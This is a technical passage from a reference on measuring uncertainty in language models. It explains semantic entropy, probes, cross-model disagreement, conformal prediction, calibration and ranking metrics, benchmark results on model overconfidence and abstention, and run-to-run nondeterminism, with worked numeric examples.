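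*Entropy* measures how spread out the probability is across groups. It is the sum of −q ln q over all groups, where q is a group's probability. The natural logarithm gives entropy in units called *nats*. Entropy is zero when one group has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more groups.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives one answer a probability of 0.5, another 0.4 and a third 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the semantic entropy is 0.94 nats. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two mean the same thing, so they are grouped with a combined probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give 0.94 in both cases.

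The program sometimes groups answers wrongly. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their automatic judgements on each of two data sets by hand and found that 92.7% and 95.5% were right. Grouping takes little computation compared with writing the answers. For ten answers, the program compares at most 45 pairs, because it checks each new answer against only one member of each existing group.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a version that needs no token probabilities. It uses each group's share of the sampled answers as its probability. For the groups of 7, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

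−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

If all ten answers are the same wrong answer, they form one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for ten identical right answers.

| Ten answers | Share of the most common answer | Deg | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same and right | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| All the same and wrong | 100% | 0 | 0 |
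| Groups of 7, 2 and 1 | 70% | 0.46 | 0.80 nats |
| Groups of 5 and 5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 nats |
| All different | 10% | 0.90 | 2.30 nats |

The third and fourth rows show that methods can rank the same sets of ten answers differently. The even split is the more doubtful case when measured by the share of the most common answer, but the less doubtful one when measured by semantic entropy, because it has only two meanings. A company that sends its most doubtful answers to reviewers would pick different ones depending on the measure.

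Semantic entropy is calculated once per question, so all ten answers get the same value, 0.80 nats. Yet an answer from the group of 7 and the lone answer would usually not deserve equal trust. A system can distinguish them by the share of the ten answers that have the same meaning (70% and 10%), or by a measure such as *semantic density*, which estimates how much probability the model assigns to answers close in meaning to a chosen one.

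Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call *confabulations*, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another attempt could easily produce a different answer. They say it does not help when a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it. The method can also raise false alarms. When the model was asked for the launch date of a television service, some answers gave only the year and others gave the full date. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the entropy was high even though the answers were compatible.

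Long texts need an extra stage, because two biographies of the same person can both be accurate and have few facts in common. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers then computed the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim. This method finds the doubtful claims within a text but requires many more requests.

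### Classifiers on internal activations

A small classifier, often called a *probe*, can learn to predict errors from the model's activations. The developer collects answers, grades them, records the activations behind each one and trains the probe to predict the grade. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation to each answer. The Capital One system works this way, and P(IK) is similar but uses the activations at the end of the question.

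Unlike agreement between answers, a classifier can in principle flag an error that the model repeats every time, if the graded examples include errors of that kind. This is consistent with the better results of activation-based methods in *Confidently Wrong*.

A classifier may fail on unfamiliar kinds of questions. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a task that involved supplying the last word of a passage. Adding examples of that task and others to the training data raised its AUROC on the last-word task to 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained a simpler classifier on one data set and used it on another.

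Some newer methods try to get the benefits of sampling repeated answers from a single answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes probes, developed by Kossen and colleagues in 2024, that predict semantic entropy from one pass through the model. This avoids most of the extra computation, but if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, and a perfect probe would also predict zero. *ChainUQ* (2026) combines a probe with a measure of how consistent the reasoning is within a single chain.

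### Disagreement between models

Comparing a model's answers with those of other models can reveal an error it repeats, if the others don't make the same one. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) calculate the disagreement between models as the average similarity of one model's answers to each other, minus their average similarity to the answers of a group of models.

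If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the similarity among its answers is 1, so they show no uncertainty. If their average similarity to the group's answers is 0.3, the disagreement between models is 0.7. If the whole group makes the same mistake, the disagreement is zero and neither measure detects the error.

Hamidieh and colleagues used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies. Generating two answers from each model took about as much computation as generating ten from one. Among the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers varied least, the models disagreed with each other clearly more when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The difference was smaller where the model's own answers varied. The method was most informative for tasks with a single right answer, such as factual questions and translation.

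Disagreement between models doesn't show which one is wrong. A strong model that knows an obscure fact may disagree with four weaker ones that don't, and the method would then treat its correct answer as less likely to be right. Hamidieh and colleagues chose models of similar size and ability and gave them equal weight. Equal weights would be harder to defend if the model under test were much better than the others.

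### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a confidence score into a set of possible answers. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and the method builds sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, apply it to multiple-choice questions as follows:

1. Collect *calibration questions* with known answers, and record the probability that the model gives to the right option of each.
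2. Subtract each of these probabilities from 1. A high result means that the model gave the right option little probability.
3. Sort the results from lowest to highest and choose a cut-off. For n calibration questions and an error rate α, the cut-off is the result at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, keep every option for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off.

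With 99 calibration questions and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th result. If that result is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08, the set contains the first two. If it gives one option 0.93, the set contains only that one.

If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 calibration questions, its result is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them. It therefore has a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off, in which case the set contains the right option. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities make the sets larger.

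The 90% guarantee is an average over questions like those in the calibration set, so the chance for a particular question may be different. Suppose that 80% of a hospital's questions are easy and their sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, while the other 20% are hard and their sets contain it only 70% of the time. The guarantee holds because the average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, but a doctor with a hard question faces a 30% risk that the set omits the right answer. Ye and colleagues warn that the scoring rule above can have this effect. They also use a rule that adds up the probabilities from the most probable option down to the right one, which does better on hard questions but produces larger sets on average.

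The guarantee also does not mean that sets with only one answer are right 90% of the time, and it no longer applies if the new questions differ from the calibration questions. For example, a hospital that calibrates the method on exam questions has no guarantee when it uses the method for patients.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, with 5,000 calibration questions and 5,000 test questions for each. The target coverage was 90%, and the lowest coverage for any model on any task was 89.56%. That shortfall is within the normal random variation for samples this large.

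Free text is harder because there is no list of options. Ye and colleagues converted all their tasks to multiple choice, partly because randomness in generated text makes its uncertainty difficult to measure reproducibly. Other versions build the set from answers sampled from the model. If every sample is wrong, the set cannot contain a right answer, whatever the cut-off.

### Lack of knowledge and ambiguous questions

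A model may give varying answers because it doesn't know the right one, because the question has several right answers, or because the question is unclear. If the model doesn't know, it should search for the answer or decline to give one. If there are several right answers, it can give any of them. If the question is unclear, it should ask what the user means.

Researchers often call uncertainty from lack of knowledge *epistemic*, and uncertainty that more knowledge would not remove *aleatoric*. The terms fit language models poorly. Uncertainty from an unclear question would count as aleatoric, for example, but the user can remove it with one more sentence. Hamidieh and colleagues call variation among one model's answers aleatoric, although a model guessing for lack of knowledge also gives varying answers. Checking what a method compares is safer than relying on its label.

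*Why Don't You Know?* tests the three cases separately, using 539 questions written in three versions each. The first version has a single right answer. The second asks for any one of several right answers, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out a detail needed to answer, as in a question that asks which club was the first to win "all three of those tournaments".

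When a question has several right answers, a model can look more uncertain than it should. If it names each of two correct factions five times in ten attempts, the semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, almost as high as for the groups of 7, 2 and 1. Token probabilities have the same problem, since N equally likely answers can each have a probability of at most 1/N. The effect was strongest in the more capable models. Every method got worse for GPT-4.1 and for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, while some improved slightly for two smaller models. The researchers suggest that a smaller model may know only one of the right answers and keep repeating it.

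Unclear questions have the opposite effect. Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the highest rate was 3.5%. The models tended to settle on one interpretation and answer consistently, so their measured uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Low semantic entropy therefore doesn't show that the model understood the question as the user meant it.

### Methods favoured by 2026 comparisons

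The studies that introduced P(True), P(IK) and semantic entropy used models that are now several generations old. Farquhar and colleagues tested models that included versions of Llama 2 and found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True). That result made semantic entropy a standard point of comparison, but it does not show which method is best for current models. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

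In more recent comparisons, combined measures do better. Del and colleagues averaged agreement and stated confidence. If two answers agree and each has a stated confidence of 80%, the combined confidence is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. In mathematics, this average reached an AUROC of 0.84 with two answers. With eight answers, stated confidence alone reached 0.81 and agreement alone reached 0.79. The two-answer combination also scored highest on average in the sciences and the humanities. One reason may be that two answers can only agree or disagree, which leaves many questions tied, and the stated percentages break the ties.

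Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods in *The Origins of Stochasticity* and ranked Deg and EigV first overall. Their ranking for answers given without written reasoning averages results from four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models. Some gaps between methods were also small. On trivia questions with the smallest Qwen3 model, Deg and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of 0.70, and BSDetector, which uses both agreement among sampled answers and the model's own assessment, had 0.72. On school mathematics with the same model, 14 of the 16 methods tested did worse than guessing.

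In *Why Don't You Know?*, the best method depended on both the model and the type of question. The researchers rejected the most uncertain answers first and measured how much this improved the rest, on a scale where 0 is no better than random rejection and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five models, semantic density was best for questions with one right answer, at 0.64, and stated confidence was second, at 0.61. When all three question types were mixed, the top scores were only about 0.43, and semantic entropy scored almost the same as the best method.

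GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored 0.86 on questions with one right answer, far above any other method for that model. But GPT-4.1 got only 28 of those 539 questions wrong, so the score depends on the confidence it stated for a small number of errors. The researchers also tested five methods that need only text on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which do not provide token probabilities. For both models, an agreement method was best on questions with one right answer, and stated confidence was best whenever the test set included unclear questions.

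For a reasoning model that provides only text, the best-supported starting point is to get two answers and combine them with the model's stated percentage confidence in each. Where confident, repeated errors would do the most damage, extra money is better spent on answers from other models, or on a classifier that uses the model's activations, if they are available, than on asking the same model again.

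## Checking whether confidence scores can be trusted

To test a confidence method, researchers collect a model's answers to questions with known solutions, grade them, and compare the grades with the confidence scores the method assigned. They check whether the scores match the observed accuracy (calibration) and whether right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones (ranking). A method can do well on one check and badly on the other.

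Suppose one run on the invented 200-question benchmark produces 124 right answers, a score of 62%. A *constant* method gives every answer a confidence of 62%. An *overconfident* method gives 99% to 112 answers, of which 93 are right (83%), and 90% to the other 88, of which 31 are right (35%). The constant method's number is accurate but doesn't help identify which answers are more likely to be right. The overconfident method does this fairly well, but its numbers are far too high.

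### Calibration error and the Brier score

To calculate *calibration error*, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%. For each bin, they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. They then average these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. With one bin per confidence level, the overconfident method has gaps of 0.16 and 0.55, giving a calibration error of 0.33. The constant method has a calibration error of zero.

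The measured calibration error depends on how answers are grouped into bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues note in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). Suppose 100 answers have a confidence of 82% and 92 of them are right, while another 100 have a confidence of 88% and 78 are right. A single bin from 80% to 90% has an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 85%, so the error is zero. Splitting the bin at 85% gives an error of 0.10. Very small bins can make the error too large, because chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a bin holds ten answers, each with a confidence of 50% and exactly a 50% chance of being right, the average gap is 0.12.

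Published calibration errors are also sometimes calculated differently. Scale AI, which publishes a leaderboard for the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, reports a root-mean-square version. This version squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The overconfident method would score 0.38 on it instead of 0.33.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a confidence of 50% in every answer always scores 0.25. For a group of answers with the same confidence c, of which a share a is right, the average works out as

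(c − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term is zero when the confidence is accurate, so a method gets its best expected score by giving the true probability. The second term is small when nearly all the answers in the group are right or nearly all are wrong, so a method scores better when it separates right answers from wrong ones. The constant method scores 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24 and the overconfident method scores 0.33, so the Brier score favours the constant method even though it cannot rank answers.

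### Ranking and the accuracy-coverage curve

AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. It depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers. With the overconfident method, 75% of right answers (93 of 124) and 25% of wrong answers (19 of 76) are in the 99% group. The right answer therefore has higher confidence in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of pairs, and the two tie in 37.5%, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

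| Method | Confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy of the 112 most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 62% for all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 62% (random choice) |
| Overconfident | 99% or 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 83% |
| Overconfident, relabelled | 83% or 35% | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 83% |

The last row replaces each of the overconfident method's numbers with the accuracy observed at that level. This makes the confidence accurate without changing the order of the answers. Anyone with enough graded examples can do this, but relabelling cannot help the constant method rank answers. A team that only needs to pick answers for review can use the overconfident method as it is. If people will read the percentages, or software will compare them with a threshold based on how serious an error would be, the team should relabel the percentages first.

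Many methods do not produce probabilities. Semantic entropy, for example, is measured in nats, so its calibration error is undefined until someone converts it to a probability. In the survey part of their comparison, Ou and colleagues list ranking as the usual test for semantic entropy, Deg, EigV and most other agreement-based methods.

An *accuracy-coverage curve* shows a system's accuracy at each level of *coverage*, which is the share of questions it answers. The system answers the questions on which it is most confident and withholds the rest. The two thresholds at Capital One are points on such a curve, with 94% accuracy at 85.6% coverage and 95% at 70.1%. The curve also depends on how often the model is right overall. If a model is right 95% of the time, withholding answers can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, however good the AUROC is.

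*Why Don't You Know?* reduces the curve to one number, the *prediction rejection ratio*. At 112 answers, the overconfident method reaches 83% accuracy, while random selection would give 62% and perfect selection 100%. The method gains 21 of the 38 percentage points possible over random selection, or 55%. The ratio is calculated the same way, but from the areas under the three curves, up to the point where the system withholds 75% of answers.

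### The noise in an AUROC

An AUROC comes from a sample of answers, so it has a standard error like any other score. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for it in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with R right answers and W wrong ones,

(standard error)² = [A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (R × W).

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random right answers both have higher confidence than one wrong answer. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one right answer has higher confidence than two wrong ones. With A = 0.75, R = 124 and W = 76, Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643. The standard error of A is 0.034, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.82.

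Suppose another method has an AUROC of 0.78. If researchers had tested the two methods on separate sets of 200 answers, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.048, so a difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. Detecting it would take about 2,000 answers per method. Researchers usually test both methods on the same answers, however, and a paired test accounts for the resulting correlation between the two AUROCs. If that correlation is 0.8 across repeated samples, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.021, which is still too large for a difference of 0.03 to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. The correlation would have to be about 0.9.

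The formula assumes that confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow distributions of a particular shape. Swapping the two groups in the formula changes the standard error only from 0.034 to 0.037 in this example, but the choice matters more when errors are rare. In *Why Don't You Know?*, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 on 511 right answers and 28 wrong ones, and the formula gives a standard error of 0.016 or 0.036, depending on the order of the groups. It is safer to resample the graded answers many times and recalculate the AUROC each time.

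### Grading rules and answer length

The standard error does not account for mistakes in grading. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested eight confidence methods on four models and four sets of questions, using seven grading rules. Changing only the grading rule changed the ranking of the methods.

Answer length explains part of this. One common grading rule, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that the answer and a reference answer share in the same order. Its usual version lowers the grade if the answer contains many other words. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" gets 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" gets 0.29. With the common pass mark of 0.5, the longer answer counts as wrong.

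Longer texts also tend to have lower probability, so a method based on word probabilities gives the longer answer lower confidence. The method then appears to have detected an error, although the answer was right. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length alone, used as a confidence score, was competitive with real methods under grading rules based on word overlap or numerical measures of text similarity, but came last when a language model did the grading.

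Random grading mistakes would do less damage than mistakes that depend on length. If a grader reversed 10% of the grades at random in the 200-answer example, the overconfident method's AUROC would fall from 0.75 to about 0.70. Every method's AUROC would move towards 0.5, and none would gain an unfair advantage. Mistakes that depend on length favour some methods over others, and collecting more answers does not remove this bias.

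To see which grading rule to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people grade each of 450 answers. Language-model judges agreed best with the human grades. This weakens some older evidence, including Kuhn and colleagues' original tests of semantic entropy, which graded answers using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5. Semantic entropy can use the probabilities of whole answers, so answer length may have affected both the confidence scores and the grades.

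A language-model judge can introduce its own biases, especially if the same model also produces the confidence scores. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human grades before using it on a new task. Multiple-choice questions and computer-checked proofs largely avoid this problem, but they cover only some of what people ask models to do.

### Several right answers and unclear questions

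A method's ranking also depends on whether the test questions have one right answer, several right answers or an unclear meaning. *Why Don't You Know?* compared 16 methods on all three kinds of question, using five models. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked or rewrote them. GPT-5 also graded the answers. In a check of 450 answers, it agreed with a human grader at least 98% of the time on each kind of question, but those answers came only from the three smallest models.

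The researchers tested the methods on four mixtures of questions. This table gives the prediction rejection ratio for six of the methods, averaged over the five models.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
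| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Average improbability of sampled answers | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the words | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Deg | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

All 16 averages fell in each of the three harder settings. The two methods that did best on questions with one right answer lost the most on questions with several. For Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.82 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 0.92 to 0.63 while accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%, so harder questions are unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

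Newer models had the same problem. For GPT-5.6, Deg fell from 0.62 to 0.18 and stated confidence from 0.48 to 0.21 when questions had several right answers. Counting the distinct meanings among the model's answers did slightly worse than rejecting answers at random.

The results for unclear questions depend partly on the researchers' decision to count any definite answer as an error, even if it is right under one reasonable reading. GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification, so all 539 of its answers to unclear questions counted as errors, compared with 28 errors on the clear versions. This definition makes sense for testing a system that should ask users what they mean, but it is less useful for estimating how likely an answer is to be right once the meaning is settled.

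A company choosing a method should therefore test it on the mixture of questions its users ask. In the most mixed setting, the three best methods in the table are within about 0.01 of each other, so cost is a better reason to choose among them.

### Calibration of frontier models

Recent tests of stated confidence show large differences between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions three times. Some questions asked for facts a model could only guess, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

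The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Their evidence is weak because the model's Brier score equals Claude Opus 4.6's to three decimal places, and the Brier score also rewards accuracy. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives a clearer example. Gemini 3 had the second-best results on its proof tasks but a calibration error of 0.27, while Claude Opus 4.5 had an error of 0.13 and an accuracy of only 41%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had the lowest error, 0.12.

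Later models can still be very overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from evidence. With clean evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence in them averaged 98.5%, but only 83% were right. The standard error of that accuracy is about 3.4 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Nearly all the model's answers were in this range, which also leaves little room to rank them by confidence. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely and was close to calibrated on clean evidence, but mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

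The most extreme result comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model settled nine of the remaining 87 over about three weeks, with results supported by Lean proofs.

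| Stated probability | Conjectures | Settled | Average stated probability | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 90.0% | 0% |

The average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model settled only 10.3% of the conjectures. The calibration error was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. A constant forecast of 10.3% would have had a better Brier score, 0.093. Part of the gap may come from how the list was made, since choosing conjectures with high estimates also tends to select overestimates. The model might look less overconfident on a list someone else made.

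The probabilities still had some value for ranking. The model settled four (24%) of the 17 conjectures with a probability of at least 75% and five (7%) of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes the Hanley and McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.10 and an interval from 0.52 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is probably larger because some conjectures were linked, with one argument settling two of them and another settling three.

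### Guessing or declining to answer

A model that is uncertain can also decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience* to test this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, reports a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In effect, the rate measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly.

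In late 2026, this rate varied widely among leading models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured a drop in OpenAI's rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

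A low rate does not show that a model's confidence ranks its answers well. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and the small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. The test also gives a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Together with the other published figures, the net score describes four models more fully.

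| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Guessing rate | Share right among right and wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 96% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 93% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 79% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% | 87% | 67 |

Each row is close to a single point on that model's accuracy-coverage curve. Claude Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer correctly, but it has fewer such questions than Claude Opus 5.5, so it gives fewer wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon gives very few wrong answers but leaves half of the questions without a full answer. The figures do not show how accurate it would be if it answered more questions.

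The best point on the curve depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above k/(k + 1). The net score uses k = 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever that chance is above 50%. With k = 4, the threshold is 80%, and subtracting four points for each wrong answer gives about 40 for both Gemini models, 31 for Claude Fable 5.2 and −4 for Claude Opus 5.5. A company that weighs errors this heavily would therefore rank these models differently from the published leaderboard.

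## Measuring noise from repeated runs

An evaluator can measure run-to-run noise directly by having the same model answer the same questions at least twice. The evaluator also has to decide what may change between runs.

### What changes between runs

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the causes of variation in agents by where they enter the system. This table is adapted from the one in that paper.

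| Cause | What differs between runs | What can hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random choice of each token | A fixed seed, if everything else is identical |
| Computation | Rounding, batch size, model version | Special software on the evaluator's own machines |
| Context | Retrieved documents, stored memory, the date in the prompt | A saved copy of the full prompt |
| Agent software | Timeouts, retries, how it reads the model's output | Fixed versions and rules, but only partly |
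| Tools and environment | Web pages, databases, the clock, users' replies | Snapshots or recorded responses |

A *seed* is the number that starts a random number generator, so the same seed produces the same random draws. It can't keep a web page unchanged or prevent a timeout. Holding more of these sources of variation constant lowers the noise, but the result then applies to fewer conditions. Someone who wants to know how an agent will do on the live web should let the pages change.

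Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In double precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies changes in batch size as the main cause of variation at temperature zero. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so a model's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Another common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives identical results.

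Thinking Machines gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

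Changing the processor or batch size can change a model's score substantially, even at temperature zero. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processors and batch sizes. With the usual 16-bit numbers, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, about the same as that of the percentage of heads in 30 independent coin flips. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero.

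Fixes are improving, but evaluators can rarely apply them to a model on someone else's server. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) got identical results from a model's main multiplications on three generations of Nvidia processors, and their method ran faster than an earlier remedy from Yuan and colleagues. In *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical agents, run-to-run instability at temperature zero disappeared for three of four models run locally but remained for the fourth and for a model on a hosted service. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still lists evaluation among the uses where people wrongly assume that output at temperature zero is reproducible.

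### Two estimates from the same grid

Suppose a model answers each of n questions K times. The simplest estimate of run-to-run noise is the standard deviation of the K run scores. The other starts with the questions. For each question, take the share of right answers, p̂, and calculate

K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂).

This estimates p(1 − p), the variance of one answer to that question. Averaging it over all questions and dividing by n gives the squared run-to-run standard error of one run. Dividing by K as well gives the squared run-to-run standard error of the average of all K runs.

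The factor K/(K − 1) corrects a bias that comes from using the estimate p̂ in place of p. The average of p̂² is p² + p(1 − p)/K, so p̂(1 − p̂) averages (1 − 1/K) × p(1 − p). With two answers per question, the uncorrected variance is half the true value on average, and with five it is 20% too low. Wang points out that adding questions does not remove this bias, because every question has it.

For the AgentLens pass rate, the uncorrected standard deviation is 1.8 passes per run. The correction raises it to 2.0 passes, or 6.3 percentage points.

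The two methods can disagree on a small grid. In the six-question grid at the start of this reference, four of the five run scores are equal. The standard deviation of all five is 7.5 points, while the within-question method gives 14.9. Neither figure is reliable with so few questions, but it is clearly partly luck that four scores matched, since half of the questions changed result between runs.

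On larger benchmarks, the within-question method gives much more stable estimates. Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions with p = 0.5, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that the estimator based on the spread of run scores had about 500 times the variance of the within-question estimator. This is because the spread is estimated from only five run scores, while the within-question method averages 100 separate estimates. The true standard error here is 5 points. Estimates would usually fall between 1.7 and 8.3 points using the spread of five run scores, and between 4.8 and 5.2 using the within-question method.

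The advantage is smaller when most questions have a p near 0 or 1. In the invented benchmark, only 40 of the 200 questions had mixed results, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 150. That is still a strong reason to keep every answer's grade instead of only each run's score.

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, use the spread of run scores to calculate a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the result of a future repetition. For one future run after K runs with standard deviation s, its half-width is

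t × s × √(1 + 1/K),

where t is larger than 1.96 because a few runs give only a rough estimate of s. With five runs, t is 2.78. If s is 1.5 points, the next score should fall within 4.6 points of the average. If the 1.5 comes from the within-question method on a large benchmark, 1.96 is close enough and the margin is 3.2 points.

### When one event affects many questions

The within-question method assumes that chance affects each answer separately. Suppose a model gets the same grades on 500 questions in each of four runs, but a search tool fails for part of the fifth run and 40 answers that are normally right come out wrong. The scores might be 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% and 62%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The within-question method would estimate that standard deviation at 0.6 points, because it treats the 40 failures as independent.

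Cooper and colleagues found one such event in practice. The standard prompt for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so runs before and after midnight used different prompts. As a result, processors that would otherwise have agreed diverged on up to 37.6% of prompts. An event like this widens the spread of run scores only if it pushes many grades in the same direction. The random seed used to train a model can also affect all of its answers at once, and Wang warns that the within-question formula does not give the spread of scores between models trained with different seeds.

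Both estimates are therefore worth calculating. With five independent runs on a large benchmark, the spread of run scores should be more than 1.5 times the within-question estimate only about 5% of the time. A ratio above 1.5 is a reason to look for an outage, an update or a changed prompt.

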